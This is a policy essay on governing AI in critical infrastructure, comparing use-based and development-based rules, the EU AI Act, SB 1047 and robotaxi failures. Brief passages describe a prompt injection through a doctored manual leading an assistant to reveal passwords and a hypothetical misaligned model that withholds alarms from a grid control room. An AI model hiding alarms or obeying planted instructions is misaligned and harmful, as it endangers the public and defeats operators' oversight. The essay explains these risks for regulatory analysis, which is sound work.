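# The limits of governing AI by its uses: critical infrastructure, unexpected failures and rules on development

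## Rules on use and rules on development

Governments can regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) or its development. *Use-based governance* imposes duties that depend on the purpose or setting of an organisation's AI use, such as choosing among job applicants or balancing electricity supply. These duties fall mainly on those who supply or operate the system for that use. *Development-based governance* imposes duties on the developer, the organisation that trains an AI model, regardless of what customers later do with the model. These duties apply during training, testing, internal use and release.

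The choice between rules on use and rules on development matters a great deal in critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as electricity, water, transport and communications whose failure would seriously harm public safety or the economy. Rules on use let a legislature forbid the use of AI to control a power grid, or permit it on conditions. But a utility can adapt a general-purpose model, which a developer trains for no particular task and which thousands of other customers may be adapting for other purposes. Much about that model is settled before the utility adopts it.

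### From training to the waterworks

Take one such model, and an imaginary water utility that ends up relying on it to recommend chlorine doses and schedule pumps.

In training, the developer chooses the data, the amount of computation and the behaviour to reward. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain that, at the core of language model training, the developer blanks out words in a body of text and the model learns to fill them in. In doing so, the model builds an internal representation of language that can also be used for tasks it wasn't trained on. The developer doesn't have to consider later uses, such as running a water system, at this stage.

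The developer also tests the model, and decides what to look for, how hard to look and what result would hold back its release. Testing a general-purpose model is hard because there is no single task to measure it against. Anderljung and Korinek (2024) note in *Frontier AI Regulation* that researchers had wide access to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, for nine months before anyone discovered how well it worked to ask the model to "think step by step".

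The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer uses the model inside the company, before release or without ever releasing it. Staff might have it write code for the next model. They might also have it trade on the financial markets, an example given in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). The developer decides which of its systems the model can access and who monitors it.

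Developers decide how to release a model as well as when. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group that the state's governor convened, gives three examples: anyone can download Meta's Llama 3.3, OpenAI let customers use GPT-4 only through its own service, and Google kept its Gopher model entirely closed. A developer that lets people download a model largely gives up the ability to change or withdraw it.

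Before a waterworks can use a model, somebody has to connect it to sensor records, operating manuals and perhaps the dosing pumps. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reserves the word "model" for the trained parameters and their architecture, and warns that legislators who fail to distinguish models from systems misallocate duties and leave gaps in enforcement. During integration, a software supplier or the utility's own engineers decide what the system may read and change. They may also fine-tune the model, training it a little further on their own data, such as ten years of dosing records. According to Wang and colleagues, the supplier or utility can do this without knowing how the developer built the original model, and the developer need not know how or why they do it.

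The utility runs the system day to day, which makes it the operator, or the "deployer" in EU law. Its managers decide which recommendations staff may follow without checking them and when to switch the system off. But if the utility accesses the model through the developer's servers, the developer can still change the model between shifts.

The people responsible for the water supply decide last and must work with the decisions everyone else has already made. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect users to have little ability to detect dangerous properties that a model acquired in training.

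### What triggers a duty, and what the duty requires

Ball and Ramakrishnan sort AI rules by what triggers them. Their example of a use-based rule is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required all businesses except small ones to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to services such as banking or health care. A *model-based rule* applies because of a property of the model, typically the amount of computation used to train it. An *entity-based rule* applies because of a property of the company, such as its revenue or research spending. The sample statute in their paper would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. Model-based and entity-based rules are both development-based, because a company becomes subject to them by building AI.

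The line between rules on use and rules on development is not always clear. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists a model's number of commercial users as one possible trigger for a rule, and compares it with the EU's extra scrutiny of online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. Such a rule could bind the developer because of something that happened after release.

What triggers a duty is separate from what the duty requires, and a legislature can combine the two freely. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a statute that would apply to any developer that had trained even one model above a set amount of computation. It would then regulate the whole company, down to how it guards against sabotage by its own staff, and most of the duties would have nothing to do with the model that triggered them. A rule triggered by use can also impose requirements further up the supply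 chain. The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), which set out the member governments' position, proposed that some requirements for high-risk systems should extend to a general-purpose system once somebody had integrated it into a high-risk one.

The trigger also limits how early a rule can apply. A developer can estimate training computation before training starts, but can get test results only once the model is finished and count users only after release. A duty that arises only when somebody supplies the model to a waterworks comes too late to prevent a mistake in training, although it can require the supplier to produce records of the training.

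Three cases show how the definitions apply. In the first, the utility fine-tunes the model, which raises the question of whether it has become a developer. The answer hardly matters under a use-based rule, because the utility's duties come from using AI to treat water. A model-based rule has to specify how much fine-tuning makes someone a developer. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have given a developer's duties to anyone who fine-tuned a very large model using at least 3×10²⁵ operations (the elementary calculations of training) at a cost of more than $10 million. A utility fine-tuning a model on its own dosing records would fall far below those thresholds, so it would have remained an operator. The original developer would still have had to take reasonable care over copies of its model, including copies that others had combined with their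 own software.

Next, suppose a developer uses an unreleased model for its own research. No waterworks or customer is involved, and the Council of the EU's draft expressly excluded systems used solely for research and development. SB 1047, by contrast, covered such use. Before using a large model for anything beyond training and evaluating that model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure with mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. Use-based rules can still apply to some of what a developer does internally. If the company used its model to trade shares, a rule on AI in finance could cover it like any other trader, as Ball and Ramakrishnan accept. Research is harder to cover because it belongs to no regulated setting.

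Finally, a law could require every developer above a certain size to forbid customers, in its terms of service, to let its models control a power grid. This would be an entity-based rule, even though its content concerns use, because it applies according to the company's size and the developer breaks the law by leaving the clause out. A utility that ignores the clause breaks a contract, but it breaks the law only if some other rule forbids what it did. Enforcing the clause would also be difficult because, as Anderljung and Korinek point out, telling harmful from beneficial use may depend on context that the developer cannot see.

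### Malfunction, misuse, attack and misalignment

People who worry about AI in infrastructure do not all have the same failure in mind.

*Malfunction* is behaviour that departs from what the operator intended when no one has misused or attacked the system. For example, the model might recommend far too little chlorine after a storm because the muddy water is unlike any in its records.

*Misuse* means that a person uses AI to cause harm. For example, someone might use prompts to get around a public chatbot's safeguards (known as jailbreaking) and obtain instructions for disabling a substation. If the substation runs no AI, a rule about AI in substations would not protect it.

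In an *attack*, someone targets the AI system itself. One method is prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the system will read. For example, a doctored equipment manual could lead a railway's AI maintenance assistant to reveal network passwords.

A model is *misaligned* when it pursues aims that its developer or operator did not intend. For example, a model rewarded in training for keeping the number of alarms low might learn to withhold alarms from the grid's control room.

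Misalignment and malfunction can look identical to the engineer on shift, since either can cause a missing alarm, but the remedies differ. More records of storm water might fix the chlorine error, whereas the withheld alarms result from what somebody rewarded in training, which the engineer may have no way of finding out. The California Legislature did not try to separate the two when it listed the incidents that developers would have to report. One entry covered any model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" where this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The other entries covered theft or escape of the model's parameters, critical failure of controls, and unauthorised use to cause critical harm. Leaving the two kinds of failure together seems sensible for a report due within 72 hours, when the developer may not yet know which one has occurred.

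Suppose the law has settled where organisations may use AI, and everybody obeys it. The dosing system at the waterworks is a permitted use, and the managers meet every condition. Things could still go wrong. The utility could prevent some of these problems, but only the developer could have prevented others, perhaps months earlier. Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system, might begin without any utility being involved.

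### How the debate arose

The European Union initially planned to regulate AI by its uses. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) addressed the risks of "specific uses of AI" and sorted them into four levels, from minimal to unacceptable. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly because a model with no set purpose has no set level of risk. In December 2022, the member governments proposed regulating such systems in high-risk uses. The European Parliament wanted stricter duties on the models themselves.

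In November 2023 that disagreement put the whole Act in doubt. France, Germany and Italy wrote in a joint paper that "the inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems" and not in the technology, according to Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023). They proposed codes of conduct for developers, with no sanctions at first. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, acknowledged the economic motive, saying that Europe had to regulate applications and not the technology if it wanted to compete at the top level.

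The negotiators settled on two tiers of rules for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming*. These added rules on development to a law that began with rules on uses. The December 2023 deal, described in the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*, placed transparency duties on all general-purpose models, including technical documentation and summaries of training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to evaluate them, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The law presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that *Beyond Training* (2026) criticises for leaving out the computation used to run a model. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026).

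In California, by contrast, a bill on development was criticized for neglecting use. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, was meant for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut a model down completely, while taking into account that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

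In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill took no account of whether a system operates in a high-risk environment and put stringent standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large one. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. The first objection would narrow the law to risky uses, while the second would extend it to more developers. Newsom still agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

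The working group he then convened reported in June 2025. Its recommendations shaped SB 53, a narrower measure now in force, which a California Assembly committee's analysis describes as a light-touch approach based on transparency. The debate over what the law should target has continued. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing in July 2025, want frontier AI law to target large developers, with a smaller role for rules on models and uses. Wang and colleagues want it to target applications and their effects. They argue that a rule covering every use of a general-purpose model can be based on little except technical properties such as computation and size, which are often poor guides to the harm a particular application might do.

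## Restricting where AI may be used in critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure should be one of the easier areas in which to regulate AI by its uses. Engineers know in advance which tasks are dangerous, and they already decide which tasks a machine may do without human approval. A legislature can build on those decisions, and it has several options besides banning AI from infrastructure.

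### From a ban to autonomy within limits

The strictest restriction is a ban, which leaves the task to people and conventional equipment. A weaker one lets the AI advise but gives it no means of acting. The law could also let the AI act after a person approves, or let it act alone within fixed limits, such as a cap on how much electricity it may redirect.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes four modes of human oversight and suggests infrastructure tasks for each. The table lists these modes alongside the four restrictions, using a company that runs a power grid as the example.

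| Restriction | Task on the grid | What people do | Closest oversight mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Choosing which districts lose power in a national emergency | Make the choice themselves | Human-in-command |
| Advice only | Predicting which transformer will need repair | Decide whether to send a crew | Human-on-the-loop |
| Action with approval | Restoring supply after a fault | Approve each step before it happens | Human-in-the-loop |
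| Autonomous action within limits | Balancing load within milliseconds | Set the limits beforehand | Human-out-of-the-loop |

The top two rows are only loose matches. Under human-in-command, people set the goals and limits but AI may still work within them, so a ban is stricter. Under human-on-the-loop, the system runs by itself while a supervisor watches and can take over, so a maintenance system might book a repair crew as well as recommend one. A legislature that wanted AI only to give advice would have to rule that out.

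When deciding how to restrict AI, how fast a task must be done matters as much as how dangerous it is. When a power line fails, the fault can spread through the grid faster than anyone can read an alarm, so requiring a person's approval would amount to banning AI from the task. The only useful restriction in that case is a limit set beforehand. Restoring supply afterwards is slower, and a mistake could send current through a line that a crew is repairing, so waiting for approval does little harm and may save a life.

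Sharma and Pursiainen expect that one system may have to switch between modes or use several at once. A rule that grants the whole system a single level of autonomy would therefore be too strict for some of its tasks and too lax for others. Setting restrictions for each task makes more sense.

### The EU's rule on safety components

The EU AI Act permits the use of AI to run a power grid, but it attaches conditions to a list of "high-risk" uses. The list includes any AI system that its supplier intends as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity (European Union, 2024, Annex III, point 2).

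The reach of the restrictions then depends almost entirely on what counts as a safety component. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them, whatever its purpose. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, point out that a test based on the consequences of failure can catch systems that at first seem unrelated to safety.

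The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May before the amendments, take a narrower view. An AI system in infrastructure counts as high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, for example by detecting dangerous faults, stopping equipment or supervising another safety system. The Commission would also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. Under the draft, a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network and software that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic are high-risk, but software that forecasts electricity demand and systems used only for cybersecurity are not.

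In the imaginary waterworks, an AI system that sets chlorine doses protects the people who drink the water but does little for the pipes, so the Commission's draft may not cover it. The system appears to be a safety component under the amended law, because too little chlorine could make people ill.

One of the European Commission's examples is hard to defend. It concerns AI systems that forecast imbalances between supply and demand on the grid, perhaps for every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could mislead companies, affect the grid's stability and so disrupt supply, but it does not count these systems as safety components because it sees no direct link to harm. The amended definition does not require a direct link, although Recital 55, part of the Act's preamble, still describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that "directly protect" it. Final guidelines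 should appear by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). They will not settle the question, because the Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission would also limit the high-risk category to systems operated by a "critical entity", an organisation that a member state has designated under a 2022 directive on resilience. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the same system falls outside the rule when an undesignated organisation runs it. A small, undesignated waterworks could therefore use the same dosing system as a large, designated one without having any of the duties. This part of the Act also excludes safety systems for nuclear energy production, because other law covers them.

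#### Exemptions

Article 6(3) lets a supplier exempt a system that is on the list but plays only a minor part in decisions. The system must do at least one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
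- prepare material for an assessment.

The supplier itself decides whether its system is exempt from the high-risk rules. It must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, and the authorities can fine a supplier that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules. The European Commission also says that a supplier cannot split a high-risk system into harmless-looking modules and exempt them one at a time. The same applies to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, when their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

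These exemptions will seldom matter in infrastructure because, as McCann FitzGerald observe, a system that directly protects a plant does more than any of the four exemptions allows. Suppliers are more likely to argue that their product is not a safety component at all. In that case the duty to register exempted systems does not apply, so people outside the company may never learn that it made this judgement.

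#### Duties and timetable

Suppliers carry most of the duties. According to Sharma and Pursiainen's summary, a supplier must show that a high-risk system conforms to the Act's requirements, document the system and make it robust. Once the system is in use, the supplier must monitor it and report incidents. The design must allow people to oversee the system, where relevant through built-in limits that the system cannot override, but fully automated operation remains legal.

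Operators have fewer duties than suppliers. Article 26 of the Act requires them to follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to trained people and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

When a supplier builds its system on another company's model, the European Union requires the two to agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will get. National authorities will supervise infrastructure systems even when one company has made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. The AI Office, the European Commission's own regulator, is responsible for supervising most other systems whose maker also made the model.

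These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Systems already in service by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private grid company that installs a system in November 2027 and leaves its design alone might never have to comply.

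### Guidance, Montana's act and nuclear command

Utilities that want to act sooner can follow joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment, such as the controllers that open valves and trip circuit breakers. Nine agencies from seven countries, including Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom, wrote the guidance. The lead authors were CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian governments' cyber security agencies.

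The guidance comes closest to a ban in its advice that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. Such models can invent plausible but false information, and engineers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. The advice does not extend to other kinds of AI or to other uses of large language models.

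For AI in general, CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend limiting its active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They warn that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. They want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation, and operators to decide beforehand how poor the AI's output must be to trigger the switch. They also tell operators to consider whether an established technology would do the job before buying AI.

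Much of the advice is about where to put the AI. Predictive models often run close to the equipment, while language models typically stay on the business network and may work on data exported from the plant. The agencies prefer that plants send data out of their network without giving the AI system a permanent way back in. An AI system that can read a turbine's temperature but isn't connected to its controls cannot turn a valve, though it can still make bad recommendations.

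The guidance is voluntary. It does, however, cover operators whatever their legal designation, and a utility can apply it without waiting for 2027.

#### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana's statute on AI in infrastructure requires much less than some descriptions suggest. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) lists it as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure", which describes the bill's first version. The text introduced in the Montana Legislature (2025) would have required operators to test and annually review a plan for keeping a facility running without the AI, and to have a way to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. Legislators removed the shutdown requirement by amendment, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, and the governor signed the bill on 16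 April 2025.

The final text of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires an operator to write a risk management policy, but allows the operator to wait until after it has deployed the AI system. The policy must be reasonable and take account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The operator may instead use a plan prepared under federal requirements. The act does not require the operator to test the policy or to have any means of switching the AI off, and it sets no penalty.

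The duty also applies only to systems that make, or substantially influence, a "consequential decision", a term the act doesn't define. The Montana Legislature copied the substance of the EU's four exemptions and added others. One of the additions excludes technology that gives information or recommendations in natural language, if an acceptable use policy prohibits unlawful content. A chatbot that advises a control room could therefore be excluded. Most of the act restrains the government rather than the operator. Any government restriction on private computing that infringes fundamental rights must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

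#### Nuclear command

Governments have come closest to banning AI outright in the control of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US Defense Department committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use these weapons.

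Both are political commitments, and no inspections verify them. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, so it does not rule out using AI to sort the radar and satellite data a president would rely on. The American commitment also covers informing the president, but a person can be in the loop and still depend on an AI system's account of what is happening.

### What restrictions do well

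Restricting where AI is used can limit the harm that a failure does. If a grid company lets AI control only one battery, which can supply 20 megawatts for an hour, the worst the AI can do is charge or discharge it at a bad moment. The company can work out in advance whether the grid would survive that, much as it plans for the sudden loss of a power station.

The cap holds only if something other than the AI enforces it. Sharma and Pursiainen point to work by the International Organization for Standardization on surrounding AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that use no AI. For the battery, an ordinary relay could cut the connection if the current went too high. The company also has to add up its caps, because a thousand such batteries controlled by the same model could all discharge at once, a much larger event than anyone had approved for a single site.

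Read-only access provides another kind of cap. CISA and ASD's ACSC give a fictional example in which an AI system tries to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The risk they list is that the company replaces equipment too early. A missed failure would surely be worse, but it would leave the company no worse off than before it bought the AI, unless the company had cancelled its ordinary inspections to save money.

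Restrictions also help preserve the ability to operate infrastructure manually. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. Staff who still restore the grid themselves, or at least work through each step before approving it, get some practice. A utility that hands the whole job to AI may find a few years later that none of its staff can use the manual mode. Whether people who approve an AI system's actions keep paying attention is a separate, empirical question.

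The greatest advantage of a restriction may be that it works even if no one understands the model. CISA and ASD's ACSC consider it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for operational technology. An inspector doesn't need such tools to see that no cable runs from the AI system to the circuit breakers. The lack of a cable protects equally against malfunction, attack and misalignment, and it still does so after the developer replaces the model with a new version.

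### Four cases at the boundary

These benefits depend on the restriction covering the systems that matter. In the four cases below, the operator is a designated critical entity and the date is after 2 December 2027, so the EU duties apply in full to high-risk systems.

#### An advisory tool whose advice operators always follow

Suppose control-room software recommends which lines to disconnect when the grid becomes unstable. If the staff have not rejected its advice once in two years, the software in practice determines which lines are disconnected.

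The EU rule applies regardless of the staff's habits. The European Commission classes any software as high-risk if it looks for anomalies in grid data to support decisions about stability or shutdown. The Commission argues that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose and therefore does not affect whether the system falls within a listed use. The supplier also could not claim that the software only does preparatory work, because the software makes a specific recommendation.

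The Commission reaches the opposite conclusion about a slightly different product, software that warns the control room of a coming outage so that staff can switch loads in time. It says this software is not high-risk because it is one precaution among several, it cannot act by itself and a false warning causes no outage. But a missing warning might contribute to an outage if staff had come to rely on the software, a possibility the Commission doesn't discuss. The Commission also treats grid anomaly detection as high-risk when it supports decisions on critical functions, but not when it flags anomalies for a person to check. This is hard to reconcile with the principle that human involvement makes no difference.

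After the July amendments, a court might ask whether a missed warning would endanger health and safety. The answer could depend on how heavily staff rely on the tool, which the supplier cannot know when it classifies the product.

#### AI-written code in conventional control software

An engineer might ask a coding model to write a program that closes a valve when pressure rises, then test the program and load it into an ordinary controller. The EU rule would not apply to that program, which follows fixed instructions and would behave the same if the engineer had written it by hand. The Act covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs, and the European Commission stresses that not all software does this.

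The program is not an AI system under the Act because it infers nothing. A lawyer could argue otherwise, since the Act's preamble excludes software that follows rules "defined solely by natural persons" and no natural person wrote these rules. But failing to meet an exclusion does not make a program an AI system. The coding model that wrote the program does infer, but its purpose is to write software and it has no part in running the plant. AI can therefore determine how a plant behaves in an emergency even if the plant contains no AI.

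The checks that the utility would apply to any control software protect it, as long as it still has engineers who can carry them out. The answer might change if the model kept rewriting the control logic while the plant ran. The model would then be an AI system taking part in operations, and could well be a safety component. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that such systems use safety thresholds or independent sensor readings to trigger human intervention.

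#### An office agent with a network path to plant systems

Suppose a utility buys an AI agent to handle email, purchasing and staff rotas. The agent runs on the business network, which can reach the plant's controllers through an old maintenance connection. If the supplier sells the agent for office work only, the EU rule does not apply, because classification depends on intended purpose and the agent is not intended to protect the plant. The systems the agent can reach do not affect its classification.

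The European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of a general-purpose system's intended purpose if the supplier's sales material presents the system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the material promotes them. Two agents with the same abilities and access could therefore be classified differently because their suppliers market them differently.

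If the utility deliberately gives the agent the job of watching for dangerous faults, it changes the agent's intended purpose and takes on the supplier's duties itself. Under the July amendments, the original supplier must help by providing technical documentation, access for testing and information about known ways the system fails. But the European Union waives that obligation if the supplier has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system, so the utility could end up responsible for a model it has no means of examining.

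The danger here is the maintenance connection, and classifying the agent would not close it. The agencies advise letting data flow out of the plant but allowing no permanent connection into it, which would deal with the problem whatever the agent's purpose.

#### A supplier that adds AI in a routine update

If the maker of a water utility's pressure-monitoring equipment sends out a routine software update that adds AI for the first time, to detect dangerous pressure changes, the EU rule applies. The European Commission gives AI pressure sensors in drinking-water networks as an example of a high-risk system, and the supplier must meet the rule's requirements before releasing the update. The exception for AI systems already in service probably does not apply, because the equipment had no AI system before the update.

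The Commission's treatment of a similar tool for gas pipelines suggests that the rule would not apply if the update only predicts when parts will need maintenance and the existing safety systems still work independently. An AI feature that has been in service since 2026 and changes a little every month is harder to classify. The duties begin only once its design has changed significantly, so regulators will probably have to decide whether many small updates can add up to one significant change.

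The supplier may not know that its customer is a critical entity, since the utility does not have to disclose its designation. The Commission says the utility can demand compliance in its purchasing contract without giving a reason. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend further contract terms. The supplier should give explicit details of every AI feature and where its model is hosted, and warn customers if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice. The utility should also be able to switch AI features off. Without terms like these, the utility could become the operator of a high-risk AI system by accepting an update, without knowing it.

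## Unexpected failures in permitted uses

When the law permits AI for a purpose, such as dosing chlorine at a water utility, it permits any system sold for that purpose, however long the supplier spent developing it. The permission also stays the same when the system changes. But the system's behavior depends on its parameters, its inputs and the equipment around it, none of which the permission specifies.

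Legislators can attach conditions to permitted uses, and the EU will require suppliers to make high-risk systems robust. This requirement sets a goal for suppliers, but it does not let anyone predict how a system will behave. A system can still do something nobody wanted even when its purpose is lawful, its operator follows every instruction and nobody attacks it.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish misalignment from what they call "pure malfunctions". They argue that pure malfunctions might still happen occasionally even if researchers solved the alignment problem, because such malfunctions are so difficult to rule out in advance.

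### Four causes of malfunction

One cause is an objective that leaves out something important. Suppose a utility uses an AI system to schedule its pumps at the lowest electricity cost. Power is cheap after midnight, so the system lets the water towers run down all evening and refills them overnight, which lowers the bills. The staff who used to schedule the pumps had always kept a reserve for the fire brigade, but they never wrote the rule down, and it was left out of the system's objective. A large fire at eleven in the evening would therefore leave the brigade short of water.

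The utility can fix this by adding the reserve to the system's instructions, but someone has to think of it first. In *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*, a column for HSToday, Mark Bailey of the US National Intelligence University describes a version for the power grid, in which an algorithm rates cutting off a whole region as "optimal" even though this sets off further failures. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on frontier AI in critical infrastructure, classes such cases as alignment failures. An engineer might just call the pump schedule a bad specification, since the system pursued exactly the aim the utility gave it.

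Systems also fail in conditions unlike those in their training data. A model that forecasts electricity demand learns how demand has varied with temperature in the past. If its records stop at 38°C, it has no data on demand at 43°C, when the grid company most needs an accurate forecast. The model may extend the old pattern or behave less predictably, but either way it produces a number that looks as reliable as its forecast for a mild day.

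Floods may have had this effect on Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities. The company paused its San Francisco service in November 2026 after several cars failed to get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). The incident is consistent with the pattern but does not prove it, because the cars may have recognised the water and had no way round it.

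Components that each work properly can fail in combination. If a grid is 10 megawatts short, an AI controller at a battery site can solve the problem by supplying 10 megawatts. But if a second company has installed a similar controller nearby, both detect the shortfall and each supplies 10 megawatts, leaving the grid with 10 too many. Each then cuts its supply by 10, and the grid is 10 short again. With three controllers the swings get bigger, from 10 megawatts short to 20 over to 40 short.

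Grid engineers keep conventional controllers from overcorrecting together by giving each one a share of the correction, which they can do because they know how the controllers respond. If two suppliers train controllers separately, neither tests its product with the other's, so both products may pass and still overcorrect when used together. Thapa and colleagues describe the same danger in AI systems meant to protect equipment, where feedback between neighbouring systems can amplify a disturbance that each was supposed to dampen.

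Finally, a permitted use can fail because the developer changes the model. Suppose a utility uses a language model, running on the developer's servers, to read engineers' fault reports and mark the serious ones "urgent". An ordinary program searches for that word and calls out a repair crew. The developer then installs a new version that is better by every measure it uses, but that writes "high priority" instead. The program finds no faults marked "urgent", so it doesn't call out a crew.

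The utility's purpose, permission and equipment are the same as the day before. If the developer offers the option, the utility could keep the old version until it has tested the new one. But Thapa and colleagues point out that infrastructure runs continuously, which leaves little time for testing, and that it can be unclear whether the supplier or the operator is responsible for approving an update.

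### Robotaxis that stopped together

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes requests confirmation of its choice from remote staff. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog built up and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

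*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials, using Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, though the same car may have stopped several times. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars got in the way of the emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the outage.

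Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early on, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. A cautious car and a remote help desk were each reasonable, but together they failed when a large fleet needed help at once.

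Waymo fixed the problem with a software update for the whole fleet. The company can now signal to its cars that there is a regional power cut. A Waymo director told a city hearing in March 2026 that cars at dark traffic lights then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", so the fix in effect removed a human check.

This makes it hard to name a restriction that would have prevented the trouble. A legislature worried about driverless cars might have required human approval at confusing junctions, which would have made the backlog worse. A rule against driving during power cuts would have applied only once the cars were already in traffic. Requiring a human driver in every car would probably have worked, but it would have ruled out driverless taxis altogether.

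A minimum number of remote staff per car would have been a more plausible condition, but someone would have had to foresee the need for it and know how many staff were enough. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars at the March hearing.

The city's problems with robotaxis continued after the update. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock when more than 100,000 people came to see the fireworks. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state that the overrides meant for emergency crews had reportedly not worked as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Some residents wanted the cars kept away from big events. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transport technology, thought this might work as a short-term measure but not a permanent one, because people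 such as hospital technicians still need to get to work.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from freeways starting 11 November 2026, after three of them drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles. The department said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

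Restricting use let the department act quickly, without first understanding why the cars kept entering closed lanes. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions on Highway 101, so the ban may have come in time to prevent the first serious accident of this kind. But the department knew which use to restrict only because the cars had already failed at it repeatedly.

A similar failure in China began with a lost connection. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped in traffic across Wuhan, some on elevated roads. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu gives the number of affected cars as at least 100, but *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the news site 凤凰网, estimates 80 to 100. The 凤凰网 article also reports several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck for almost two hours. Police said no one was injured.

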